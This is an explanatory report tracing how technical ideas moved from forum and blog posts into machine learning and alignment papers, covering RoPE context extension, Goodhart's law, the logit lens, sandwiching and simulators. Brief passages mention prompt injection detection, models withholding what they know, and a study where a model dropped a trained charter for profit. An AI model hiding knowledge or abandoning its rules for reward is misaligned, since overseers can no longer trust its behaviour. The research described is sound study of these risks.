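A version of the Wikipedia experiment could measure how often independent invention happens. Researchers would recruit forum users with finished drafts, publish a random half immediately, and seal the rest for two years. Reviewers who didn't know which drafts were public would then look for the same ideas in papers by other people. Any match with a sealed draft would have to be independent, unless someone had leaked the draft.

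Suppose the ideas in 30 of 300 published drafts and 18 of 300 sealed ones later appeared in papers. About 18 of the 30 matches would probably have happened anyway, leaving 12, or 40 per cent, to attribute to publication. This would be a net figure, because some researchers might drop a project after seeing someone else post the idea. It would also be imprecise, because the difference of 4 percentage points between the groups has a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to about 8. Even 600 drafts might not be enough.

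Measuring changes in wording instead could also require a large sample. If posts varied as much as the chemistry articles and had a third of their effect, a study would need about 290 posts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect. For a tenth of the effect, it would need about 3,200 posts, more than Kirchner and colleagues collected from the Alignment Forum in 2022.

Keeping the sealed drafts secret would also be difficult, because authors talk to colleagues, and people discussing a published post may work out an idea that is still in a sealed draft. Both would make the published and sealed groups more alike and hide some of the effect of publication. Using a new term in each draft would make borrowing easier to recognise. Planting errors, as directory publishers do, would work even better but would mislead readers.

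The main ethical problem is the delay in publication. A sealed draft might contain a useful safety method or a warning about a model already in use, and its author could lose credit to someone who published first. An ethics board would probably insist on excluding urgent findings and letting authors withdraw at any time. A dated copy held by a third party could later prove who had the idea first, but the draft would still have gone unread for two years. People might reasonably refuse to submit their most promising ideas, and the study would then provide little evidence about the posts most likely to influence papers.

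Randomising promotion would be easier to justify, because nobody would have to withhold a post. A forum could publish every post as usual and randomly choose which of the good ones to feature on its front page or in a newsletter. It could repeat this every week for years. But this would measure only the effect of additional readers. Since every post would be public, it couldn't show how many of the ideas would have reached papers if nobody had posted them.

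## How have technical ideas moved from posts into machine learning papers?

Few machine learning ideas have a public record that runs from a first post to a published paper. The best example is a set of methods for extending language models' context windows, the amount of text they can process at once. Between June and August 2023, these methods went from a hobbyist's blog to Reddit, then into popular software, and then into a paper. Most of the people involved credited one another, so researchers can use the case to check which tracing methods would have found the links.

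### Rotary position embeddings

Meta's first LLaMA models could process 2,048 tokens. They keep track of word order with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in a 2021 paper. To decide how much attention to give an earlier token, the model compares two lists of numbers, one from each token. RoPE splits each list into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle that depends on the token's position m:

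Angle of pair j = m × θ_j, where θ_j = b^(−2j/d)

In the smallest LLaMA model, each list has d = 128 numbers, so j runs from 0 to 63. The base b is 10,000. The comparison depends only on the difference between the two tokens' angles, and therefore on how far apart the tokens are.

The fastest pair completes a turn every 6.3 tokens, while the slowest needs about 54,000 and so covers less than 4 per cent of a circle in 2,048 tokens. In a longer text, the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training, and the model's predictions fail.

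### The same fix, a week apart

In June 2023, a blogger called kaiokendev found a fix while training SuperHOT, an add-on that adapts LLaMA to adult content. The fix was to squeeze the positions of a long text into the range the model already knew:

New position = m × L / L′

Here L is the original window and L′ the longer one. Extending the window from 2,048 tokens to 8,192 means dividing each position by four, so position 8,000 becomes 2,000 and position 3 becomes 0.75. The model's description page, *SuperHOT Prototype 2 w/ 4-8K Context*, credits the underlying intuition to another researcher, Ofir Press. kaiokendev had tried several other changes, including one based on results by Su, but only the scaling worked consistently. The training set had just 1,200 examples.

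About a week later, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) published the same formula in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*. They worked at Meta and tested it on models with up to 65 billion parameters. After 1,000 steps of further training, the models could use 32,768 tokens. Without the formula, more than 10,000 steps had extended the usable window only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. They also proved that the bound on attention scores is about 600 times smaller for positions that fall between known ones than for positions beyond the training range.

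Chen and colleagues cited the "concurrent blogpost" and wrote that they learned of it right before their release. Their account is believable, partly because they volunteered it. It also would have been hard to plan and run all the experiments, prove the theorem and write the paper in a week, especially since some of the training runs used 128 high-end processors. Later papers repeat that the two discoveries were concurrent or independent, but they seem to rely on Chen and colleagues' statement, so they add little evidence.

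### From Reddit to a conference paper

Days after Meta's paper, a Reddit user called bloc97 posted an improvement, crediting both the paper and the SuperHOT blog. Position interpolation slows every pair equally, including the fast ones that help the model tell neighbouring tokens apart. bloc97 drew on neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory, which describes how neural networks learn. It implies that networks have trouble learning fine detail if their input lacks high frequencies. The "NTK-aware" method therefore leaves positions alone and raises the base:

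New base = b × s^(d/(d−2)), where s = L′/L

The exponent slows the slowest pair by a factor of exactly s and leaves the fastest unchanged. With s = 4 and d = 128, the base rises from 10,000 to about 40,900. The change took three lines of code. bloc97 reported deriving the formula over lunch and lacking the resources to train a model with it, but it let the smallest LLaMA model handle 4,096 tokens with no further training.

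Another Reddit user, emozilla, soon proposed recalculating s as a text grows, so that short texts keep the original angles. emozilla's post credited kaiokendev, according to an excerpt in *LLM Context Length Extension*, a set of online notes. The NTK-aware method did worse than position interpolation once a model had further training, and bloc97 then corrected this with "NTK-by-parts". This version treats pairs differently according to how many turns they make within the original window. Pairs that make more than 32 turns keep their speed, those that make less than one are slowed by a factor of s, and those in between get a mixture. bloc97 submitted the correction as a change to emozilla's public code.

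For an extension from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, the formulas give these numbers of tokens per full turn:

| Pair | Original | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | NTK-by-parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest (j = 0) | 6.3 | 25 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Middle (j = 32) | 628 | 2,513 | 1,271 | 2,062 |
| Slowest (j = 63) | 54,000 | 218,000 | 218,000 | 218,000 |

Programmers put the posts to use before any paper described them. In *Implement customizable RoPE*, jxy proposed adding both kinds of scaling to llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, and listed kaiokendev, Chen and colleagues, and bloc97 as sources. The project's maintainer hesitated because "new RoPE scaling techniques" were "popping up by the hour", but accepted the change on 15 July 2023. In *llama*, cebtenzzre (2023) later made a proposal that began as an implementation of NTK-by-parts. On 31 August, cebtenzzre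 noted that the paper was out and that the method was now called YaRN.

In that paper, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, combined NTK-by-parts with one new step. They divided the attention scores by a "temperature" t, which controls how sharply the model concentrates its attention:

√(1/t) = 0.1 × ln(s) + 1

*YaRN*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024, extended Llama 2's context window from 4,096 tokens to about 128,000. It reported needing a tenth of the training tokens that earlier methods did.

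The Reddit users later co-wrote a paper. Peng and colleagues included usernames in the author line of an early version, which identifies Bowen Peng as bloc97 and Jeffrey Quesnelle as emozilla. They cited all the posts, including their own, and described part of the paper as a complete account of "previous unpublished works".

kaiokendev isn't an author. emozilla, in *Work on a paper*, had invited the blogger to write one together, adding: "I wouldn't want to publish anything without you as an author." kaiokendev replied with contact details. YaRN's reference list names kaiokendev as a co-author of LLongMA, a model extended by position interpolation, but the public record doesn't explain why the collaboration didn't continue to YaRN. The new parts of YaRN came after kaiokendev's contribution, so a citation may have been the appropriate credit.

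### Testing the methods on this case

A search for shared wording would probably have missed the link between bloc97's post and YaRN. The post's long title is in the paper's references, but text-reuse programs usually remove reference lists. In the explanations of the method, the longest shared phrase appears to be "Neural Tangent Kernel (NTK) theory", which at five words is too short for a 7-gram search to find.

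Searching for "NTK-aware" would have led straight to the post. Matching the post's author to the paper's author list would also have worked, at least with the early version, which includes Reddit usernames. The later version omits them, so a tracer who had only that version would have to infer the match from the contact addresses.

Matching authors or terms would not have connected kaiokendev's post with the paper by Chen and colleagues. The two have no author in common, and kaiokendev jokingly called the technique "dilated RoPE" instead of position interpolation. Comparing the formulas would have revealed the match immediately, but without the paper's paragraph about concurrent work, someone tracing the idea could easily have mistaken the match for borrowing.

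In one place, the later version of YaRN mistakenly gives the position formula as s × m instead of m/s, although the appendix has it right. If another paper repeated the mistake, it probably took the formula from YaRN and not from the blog.

### How later papers credit the posts

*Qwen Technical Report* (2023), which describes Alibaba's language models, cites bloc97 for NTK-aware scaling. It then calls the dynamic version "a trivial extension" that Peng and colleagues later discussed formally, without mentioning emozilla there. *Length Extrapolation of Transformers* (2023), a survey, cites emozilla and both of bloc97's contributions.

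Another survey, *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024), credits "the Reddit user 'bloc97'", and its account of the posts seems to come from YaRN. Where Peng and colleagues wrote in YaRN that "two improvements" had followed "with different emphasis", the survey has "two enhanced versions" that focus on "different aspects". The survey also lists Meta's Code Llama as using NTK-by-parts, but Meta's developers only changed the base.

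Other papers omit the posts. *PSC* (2025) credits the original proposal of position interpolation to Chen and colleagues, without naming kaiokendev. *Untie the Knots* (2024) describes the NTK-aware method without a citation next to it, but cites YaRN, through which readers can find the post. By contrast, *LaMPE* (2025) cites two of Su's posts by title, one of which is probably the work that kaiokendev had tried to replicate.

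These papers aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often authors credit the posts. But they suggest that YaRN helped preserve the credit by giving later authors a paper that listed the posts. kaiokendev didn't follow the blog with a similar paper, and Meta's paper was an obvious alternative to cite.

### A post that papers cite

emozilla's post has become a source for choosing the base when training long-context models. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) cites it by username for the rule that the base should grow with the window. The researchers tested the rule on a version of Llama 3 whose base was 500,000. For a window of 64,000 tokens, the rule suggests a base of about 4 million, but 8 million worked better. For 512,000 tokens, it suggests about 64 million, and they settled on 128 million.

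The citation is slightly misplaced, because it credits emozilla's Reddit post for a rule that bloc97 had posted there earlier. When jxy added the method to llama.cpp, the formula from bloc97's post had the exponent 64/63, which is d/(d−2) for d = 128. emozilla added a way to adjust the scaling as the text grows.

The rule was still in use in 2026. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) applies it to models that process images as well as text, and calls it "Dynamic-NTK". To extend the context from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the researchers raised the base from 1 million to 4 million. Their introduction to the rule closely resembles the one in the 2024 paper, so they may have learned of it there.

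A search for "Dynamic NTK" would find both papers and lead to emozilla's post, but discovering that the formula was older would take some reading. Checking for shared authors wouldn't help, since neither Reddit user needed to be involved in either paper. A search for shared wording would miss even the apparent link between the two papers, because the passages that introduce the rule have no sequence of seven words in common.

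### A post with disputed influence

In August 2023, shortly before YaRN came out, *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring et al., 2023) raised RoPE's base from 10,000 to 1,000,000. The paper presented this as an alternative to Chen and colleagues' linear scaling and didn't mention Reddit in its explanation. In September, *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (Xiong, Liu et al., 2023) described the same kind of change and called it "ABF", for adjusted base frequency. Both teams worked at Meta, and Wenhan Xiong was on both papers.

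Peng and colleagues classify both bloc97's method and Code Llama's as NTK-aware scaling. This is mathematically fair, since both change the same number for the same purpose. bloc97 made the change about two months before Code Llama, but this doesn't show that Meta got the idea from bloc97.

There is some evidence that Xiong and colleagues could have seen bloc97's post. Chen and colleagues, also at Meta, had linked to a thread in the same Reddit community a few days before bloc97 posted there. However, Xiong and colleagues describe reaching the idea another way. They asked models to repeat the first sentence of a long input, found that the models failed beyond about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, and attributed this to RoPE weakening attention between distant tokens. They raised RoPE's base to reduce that effect, whereas bloc97 wanted to preserve high frequencies.

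Code Llama also used a base 24 times larger than the formula in bloc97's post gives. Its training sequences grew from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, for which the formula gives a base of about 41,000. The difference is only weak evidence against influence, since Peng and colleagues note that the best base usually has to be found by experiment. Still, RoPE has few numbers to adjust and several teams were trying to extend it that summer, so independent invention seems at least as likely as borrowing. Dated drafts or internal code from Meta could settle the question.

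None of the three tracing methods would have flagged it. Code Llama describes the method using the term "base period" rather than "NTK-aware", and neither Peng nor Quesnelle is among its authors. The formula is the distinctive part, but programs that keep only words would discard it. Meta's name for the method, ABF, has since spread. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists InternLM2, SmolLM2, Phi-4 and Qwen-3 among the models that use ABF, though it expands the abbreviation as "adaptive base frequency". Someone tracing the idea from that name would probably stop at Xiong and colleagues and never reach Reddit.

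### The bias in documented cases

Well-documented cases are a biased sample, because we know about them only because someone recorded the credit. bloc97 and emozilla had a good reason to cite their own posts, and Chen and colleagues chose to mention a blog they could have ignored. Both papers credit their sources, so neither is strictly an example of uncited influence.

The ideas were also unusually easy to trace. Each was a short formula with working code, and other people could test it the same day and post a graph. A general argument about what to study next would leave far less evidence, as would a suggestion from a commenter who never wrote a paper.

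Testing tracing methods only on documented cases may overstate how well they work. Suppose posts influenced 100 papers, and 20 of those papers credited the posts. If a name search finds 18 of the 20, it appears to detect 90 per cent of cases. But if it finds only 16 of the other 80, it has found 34 of the 100, so its true rate is 34 per cent.

A fairer test would start with the posts. Researchers could list every technical proposal made on one forum in a particular month, including those that nobody seems to have used, and look for each in later papers. They would still miss some influence, but their sample would no longer depend on whether anyone had credited the posts.

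## What has alignment research taken from posts?

Alignment researchers have taken terms, methods and experimental designs from posts, and the people who first turned a post into a paper have usually credited it. Credit tends to disappear later, when other authors cite only the paper. Four posts from 2017 to 2022 each have a clear successor in the research literature, so readers can compare what the post contained with what the paper added.

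### Kinds of contribution

Alignment research has taken problems, vocabulary and research agendas from posts. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra published a report on the Alignment Forum about "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when it could give a more convenient answer. In another post, Scott Garrabrant named the ways a measure can stop tracking the goal behind it. Cotra also wrote an agenda in 2021 that proposed work for other researchers on how to practise supervising models that know more than their supervisors.

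Posts also report early experiments. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described a simple way to see, partway through a language model's calculations, what it is about to predict. A year later, nostalgebraist reported that the method reveals little about a family of models called GPT-Neo.

Criticism is easy to overlook as a contribution. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objected that one of Garrabrant's categories was too broad to be useful and that another didn't match the law he named it after.

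Vocabulary is the easiest of these to trace. Criticism may leave no trace, because if a post persuades someone to abandon a project, there is no paper to examine.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. For example, if a government judges schools by test scores, teachers may drill pupils for the test, making the scores a worse measure of what the pupils know.

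Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), posted on LessWrong, divides such failures into four types. Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated them with basketball, using height as the measure and skill as the goal:

- Regressional: selecting for a measure also selects for whatever separates it from the goal. Height helps, but the best player isn't the tallest.
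- Causal: changing the measure may not change the goal, if the measure doesn't cause it. Garrabrant's example reverses the roles, with someone who takes up basketball in order to grow taller.
- Extremal: the usual relationship may fail at extreme values. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- Adversarial: other people have an incentive to game the measure. Hopeful players may lie about their height.

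The regressional type has the simplest mathematics. Suppose the measure M equals the goal G plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions centred on zero. Then:

Expected G, given M = M × variance of G / (variance of G + variance of noise)

If the goal and the noise vary equally, an option that scores 4 on the measure is worth only 2 on average. Garrabrant points out that it is still the best option to choose.

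Less than three months later, Garrabrant announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2018) that David Manheim had "helped write up my taxonomy as a paper". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) cite the post in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and present their work as an expansion of it. They describe a regulator who can't observe the true goal and so accepts any state of the world in which the measure passes some threshold. They also split three of the four types into subtypes. Extremal failures, for instance, can happen because the regulator's model was too simple, or because the world works differently at the extremes. One adversarial variant is the "cobra effect", named after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. The paper leaves out the post's advice on reducing each problem.

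This is the only one of the four lineages in which a search for shared wording would easily succeed. The 25-word definition of the regressional type is identical in the post and the paper, which gives 19 shared 7-grams. A 35-word passage explaining the mathematics differs only in its variable names, but it shares no 7-grams. Garrabrant used U for the measure and V for the goal, while the paper uses M and G, and these changes interrupt every run of seven words. Both texts also quote Goodhart's own 17-word statement of the law, so that match comes from a third source.

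Garrabrant's post sorted these phenomena into groups and named them, but the underlying ideas are much older. Manheim and Garrabrant say that Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's. In that law, the social scientist Donald Campbell warned that people will corrupt any indicator used to make decisions about them. They also mention the Lucas critique, a related argument in economics. Garrabrant's post lists regression to the mean and the winner's curse, both familiar to statisticians, as examples of the regressional type.

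The critic's complaint about the regressional type is fair, since Garrabrant identified the adversarial type as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. The complaint that "adversarial" is too broad applies less to the paper, which divides that category into four.

Researchers are still studying Goodhart's law. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, an ICML workshop paper, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi examine when optimising a measure helps with the intended goal and when it does harm, and they treat causality as a central question. Economists were asking about causality decades earlier, so this focus isn't evidence that they drew on Garrabrant.

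### The logit lens

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, processes text through a stack of layers. The largest version has 48 layers and represents each token as a list of 1,600 numbers, which every layer adjusts. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a matrix to produce a score, called a logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction for the next token.

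In nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), the idea is to apply that final step early, skipping the remaining layers:

Logit lens at layer k = LayerNorm(h_k) × W

Here h_k is the list of numbers after layer k, LayerNorm rescales it, and W is the matrix that the model normally uses only at the end. The early layers often gave nonsense, or a wrong word of the right kind. The middle layers usually gave a decent guess, which later layers refined. In a passage about a "model with 175 billion parameters", the guess after "175" was "million" before it changed to a comma in the final output. nostalgebraist also published a notebook of code, so readers could try the method on their own text within minutes.

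*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on more models and found two faults. The method was unreliable, since it gave no readable predictions before layer 21 of one GPT-Neo model, and in most layers of two other models its top guess was often the token the model had just read. It was also biased, because even its readable predictions favoured some tokens far more than the model's final output did. This difference was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers of the GPT-Neo model. By the same measure, the final outputs of two models that differed in size by a factor of 75 were only 0.0068 bits apart.

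One cause is that different layers can represent the same information in different ways. nostalgebraist had anticipated this, pointing out that the trick would fail on a model whose layers each rotated the numbers before doing anything else. The tuned lens corrects for it by adding a matrix A and a list of numbers b for each layer:

Tuned lens at layer k = LogitLens(A_k × h_k + b_k)

Belrose and colleagues trained each A and b to bring the layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. The new lens predicted text much better and had less bias. When they removed individual features from the model's calculations, the features that most affected the lens's predictions also tended to be the ones that most affected the model's (a rank correlation of 0.89 in the layer they report). They also used the lens to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in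 a model's input. Detection was nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, but an existing method matched or beat it on all but one.

The researchers cite the post and thank nostalgebraist "for discussions leading to this paper", so the blogger is almost certainly not one of the paper's eight authors. Comparing author lists would therefore miss this connection, but searching for "logit lens" would find it.

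An academic paper had used a similar method some months before the post. In January 2020, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers*, applied the final step of BERT, an earlier language model from Google, to each of its layers. In most of the models they tried, this recovered more than 80 per cent of the input tokens from the intermediate layers. They used the result differently, copying some of the layers to make the models deeper and slightly more accurate.

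nostalgebraist wrote that the observation seemed to be new, and a commenter later found the paper and asked readers to cite both. This looks like independent invention. The techniques are nearly the same, but BERT learns to reconstruct its input and GPT-2 learns to predict the next token, so Kao and colleagues saw the input in every layer, while nostalgebraist saw the prediction forming. In their history of the method, Belrose and colleagues credit nostalgebraist and don't mention Kao. They do report that another team had just proposed something similar to the tuned lens, so the same line of work may have produced two independent inventions in three years.

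### Sandwiching

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a model that may know more than its supervisors. Researchers had discussed it in papers since at least 2016 and proposed solutions, such as having two models debate in front of a human judge. These solutions were hard to test because no model yet outperformed people in general.

Cotra, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggested using tasks on which a model already has more relevant knowledge than some people but less than experts. GPT-3 had probably absorbed more medical knowledge than the average Reddit user, but was as likely to imitate that user as to give the best advice it could. In a "sandwiching" experiment, non-experts try to get expert-quality work out of the model without help from experts, who only check the results at the end. If a technique works reliably in these experiments, it might also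 work on future models that no expert can check.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, carried out the first such experiment at Anthropic, about 20 months after the post. They gave people multiple-choice questions of two kinds. Some came from MMLU, a collection of specialised exam questions. Others came from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each. They could chat with a language model that often made mistakes. The average accuracies were:

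| Who answered | Exam questions (%) | Timed reading (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, combined by weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone, and much higher than people alone. They were also overconfident. Answers given the maximum confidence of 99 per cent in the combined vote were right 81 per cent of the time on the exam questions and 88 per cent of the time on the reading.

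The experiment tested an easier version of Cotra's proposal. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. Bowman and colleagues also revealed the correct answer after each question, which removed the hardest part of the problem, which is deciding without an expert whether a method can be trusted. They excluded one of the five participants in each task because that person did better alone than the model did. With only four people left per task, the result shows that such experiments are feasible, but it provides little evidence on whether chatting would be a safe way to supervise a stronger model.

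Bowman and colleagues credit Cotra repeatedly and call the proposal "as-yet-untested". The post and the paper share no authors, but Jared Kaplan, the paper's last author, had commented on a draft of the post, and Cotra gave feedback on the paper. The acknowledgements record this contact, which a search for shared authors would have missed.

Sandwiching also had forerunners. Cotra discussed a 2020 project in which OpenAI researchers used human feedback to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. Bowman and colleagues point to a large literature on people making decisions with AI assistance, including a 2021 study in which an AI system's explanations made people trust it too much. That study is relevant to the overconfidence Bowman and colleagues found. Sandwiching was new in the way it arranged non-experts, a model and experts to test oversight.

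At least one later paper, *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024), attributes both the sandwiching proposal and its first test to a single reference, evidently the paper by Bowman and colleagues, instead of crediting Cotra for the proposal. A reader could still reach Cotra's post through the Bowman paper.

### Simulators and role play

Before language models became capable, people who wrote about AI risk mostly imagined an AI as an agent with a goal. According to blogger Scott Alexander's *Janus' Simulators*, they also considered designs such as an "oracle" that only answers questions. In September 2022, the LessWrong user janus argued in the post "Simulators" that GPT-3 and similar models fit none of these categories.

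janus compared a language model to the laws of physics. The laws determine how a person or a rock will behave, but they don't want what the person wants. In the same way, a model trained to predict text can produce a villain with a plan and then, a paragraph later, the mistake that ruins it. janus called the model a "simulator" and the characters it produces "simulacra". On this view, it is a mistake to ask what the model wants without saying which character one means.

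Eight months later, Murray Shanahan, a well-known AI researcher, and two co-authors drew the same distinction in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). They define the simulator more exactly, as the model together with the procedure for choosing each next token and a suitable user interface. They argue that the simulator is more powerful than any of its characters because the characters exist only through it, but also weaker because a character can at least play the part of an agent with goals. They also point out that if a chatbot can send email, it matters little whether it is really acting for itself or only playing someone who is.

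*Role play with large language models* concludes that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down". janus had made a similar point in a passage quoted by a commenter on the EA Forum post *llms cannot usefully be moral patients*. In it, janus looks for a word for something that role-plays without anyone "behind the mask". The commenter was correcting a reader who thought janus believed in a hidden creature behind the characters, so the meaning of the concept had begun to change even on the forums.

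The paper appears to cite janus's post for the distinction. Because janus is a pseudonym, readers can't tell from the paper's byline of real names whether janus also helped write it.

The idea of a model with many characters is older than the post. janus quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote soon after GPT-3's release in 2020 that GPT-3 was like a chameleon that could take the shape of many agents. janus also credits a short forum post from 2019. The framing leads to few predictions that wouldn't also follow from saying that the model predicts the next token, so it probably helps mainly by making such reasoning easier.

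Later authors often know the idea from the paper. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) cites Shanahan and colleagues for "the simulacra and simulator framing". *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) cites the version that *Nature* published in November 2023. An author who wants to discuss simulated characters can now cite *Nature* and has little reason to look for a forum post.

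### Posts and company blogs as sources today

Two of the four papers give a rough idea of how often alignment research cites posts. Manheim and Garrabrant list seven references, two of them LessWrong posts, and Bowman and colleagues list 31, three of them Alignment Forum posts. Posts therefore make up 5 of the 38 references, or 13 per cent. In İlter's survey papers on language models, grey literature of all kinds made up about 3.7 per cent of references. Kao and colleagues, whose paper isn't about alignment, cite no posts among their 13 references. The 13 per cent figure is surely too high for alignment research as a whole, because the two alignment papers developed ideas from posts.

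Alignment papers still cite posts, as *Mind the Gap!* did in 2025. Forum writers also still use the older ideas. At least 20 LessWrong posts from 2025 and 2026 link to nostalgebraist's, including several about detecting hidden behaviour in models.

Research that companies publish themselves has also become an important source. OpenAI released its GPT-2 report on its own website in 2019, and many reference lists cite it like a journal article, as volume 1, issue 8 of the "OpenAI blog". Belrose and colleagues cite it, along with Anthropic research on how models represent concepts, which was also published on a company-run site. Authors seem much more comfortable citing a company than a pseudonymous forum user, even when neither's work has been peer reviewed.

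One drawback of relying on companies is that they may not publish enough detail for anyone else to repeat their work. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) examined a technique that Anthropic researchers, among others, had reported as promising. Developers using it first train a model on documents that describe how it should behave, then teach it to act as an assistant. Companies don't always disclose how they prepare these documents, so Baines and colleagues used the best public information they could find.

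The researchers invented a shipping company and trained a model on documents about a charter that put fairness rules ahead of profit. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which following the charter and seeking profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. A second version, for which 164 of the practice examples (2 per cent) favoured profit instead, followed it 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, both versions endorsed the charter about equally.

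This negative result is useful, though Baines and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may differ from the companies' methods. A company could reasonably reply that its own version works better, and outsiders could not check this.

### Were the forums an echo chamber?

Supporters of the forums argue that posts let people work on alignment before conferences would accept it. The founders of the Alignment Forum meant it to do the job of a journal. Critics, including some academics who work on AI safety, have described the forums as an echo chamber that nobody else reads. Forum users probably neglected academic work too, since they have complained that academic papers are hard to connect to the risks they care about.

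Other researchers also read the forums. A teaching chapter by the Bau Lab, a university research group, credits "an anonymous blog post" with the first attempt to look inside a GPT-like model using the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues list several earlier studies that used the method, and *Nature* published a paper built on the same distinction as janus's post.

A milder version of the criticism is better supported. Most of the people who turned these posts into papers were already close to the forums. Garrabrant co-wrote the paper on his own taxonomy, Kaplan had read Cotra's proposal before it was public, and several of the tuned lens paper's authors worked at organisations with ties to the alignment community. Readers with less connection to the forums often learned of the ideas only after someone had written a paper about them.

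The case for early access is plausible but unproven. Cotra's proposal is the best example, because it had no results to report and a machine learning conference would probably have rejected it, yet it led to an experiment within two years. But other formal routes were open. Kao and colleagues released a technique much like the logit lens as a preprint, and researchers had described debate and similar oversight methods in preprints by 2018. In 2017, NeurIPS accepted a paper on learning from human preferences, now a standard alignment method. None of the four cases includes a rejected submission, so they can't show that a post was the only option.

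Alignment has since become a mainstream subject. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the priorities of AI2050, a $125 million research programme funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Aligning AI systems' goals with human goals is third on the list. The forums may have helped make alignment mainstream, but so may the success of language models, which made the problem much easier to take seriously.

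We also can't tell from four successes how useful the typical post was. Most of the Alignment Forum posts that Kirchner and colleagues collected may have had no effect on any paper. Long theoretical arguments may have had less influence than these four posts, or they may have had just as much but left fewer signs of it.

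## What do publication and review rules leave out?

Conference and preprint rules seldom stop an author from citing a post, but much of what a post contains doesn't fit in a paper. Papers omit the comment thread and most of the failed attempts and tentative reasoning. Some arguments never become papers because arXiv rejects them or no conference suits them. Authors may also leave out the link to the post, probably more from habit and guesses about how reviewers will react than because of any rule.

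### From post to manuscript

An author who wants to formally publish a post that makes a purely conceptual argument has few venues to choose from. Machine learning conferences mostly judge papers by their experiments and proofs. ICML opened a separate track in 2024 for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. These tracks suit an author with a firm opinion better than a forum user who has described a puzzle and can't yet solve it.

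Failed attempts also tend to disappear when an idea is rewritten as a paper. kaiokendev's page on SuperHOT mentioned both the change that worked and others that hadn't. A conference author has a page limit and reviewers to convince, so failed attempts are the obvious thing to cut, even though they might save the next researcher a week.

Papers have no equivalent of a comment thread. For example, the comment about Kao and colleagues' earlier work is still below the logit lens post, but the tuned lens paper's history of the method leaves that work out.

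Claims can also change in strength. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, posted "The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective" on the Alignment Forum in August 2022 and put a preprint on arXiv within weeks. In the preprint's abstract, he argued that without substantial action, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) "will likely" pursue goals that people would find very undesirable. Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann later joined as authors, and ICLR accepted the paper for its 2024 conference. The claim in the later abstract is only that AGI systems "could" learn such goals.

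The support for the argument also changed. Ngo first proposed to explain the danger by walking through an imagined training process, as Cotra had done in an earlier report. In the later abstract, the three authors proposed to review emerging evidence instead. The later version is more useful to most readers because they can check the evidence, and more of it existed by then. But they can't tell from it how worried Ngo was in 2022 or who wanted the softer wording. A co-author or a reviewer may have asked for it, or Ngo may have become less sure.

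### The case for moving posts to arXiv

In August 2022, LessWrong users debated whether more alignment posts should go on arXiv. Supporters mostly argued that this would make the posts easier to find. Google Scholar indexes arXiv papers and counts their citations, and a visible citation count attracts more readers, some of whom cite the paper in turn. A former research consultant added that when they prepared evidence summaries for companies and governments, they almost always left out anything missing from Google Scholar or a publication archive. Even the user who opened the debate thought most LessWrong posts did not belong on arXiv, and wanted to move only those that already resembled research papers.

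Sceptics replied that a search for an AI safety topic already brings up the forums, and that a PDF is harder to browse than a web page. These are fair points for people who search the open web, but they don't help the consultant.

Estimates of the effort needed to put a post on arXiv varied widely. Supporters thought that submitting a finished PDF could take less than an hour, and a user with 28 arXiv papers put it at under 15 minutes, although first-time submitters may need an endorsement from an established author. As a rule of thumb, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks suggested submitting a post only if it had taken more than 300 hours to create, and matching the format of a major conference, because annoyed moderators would make it harder to reach other researchers.

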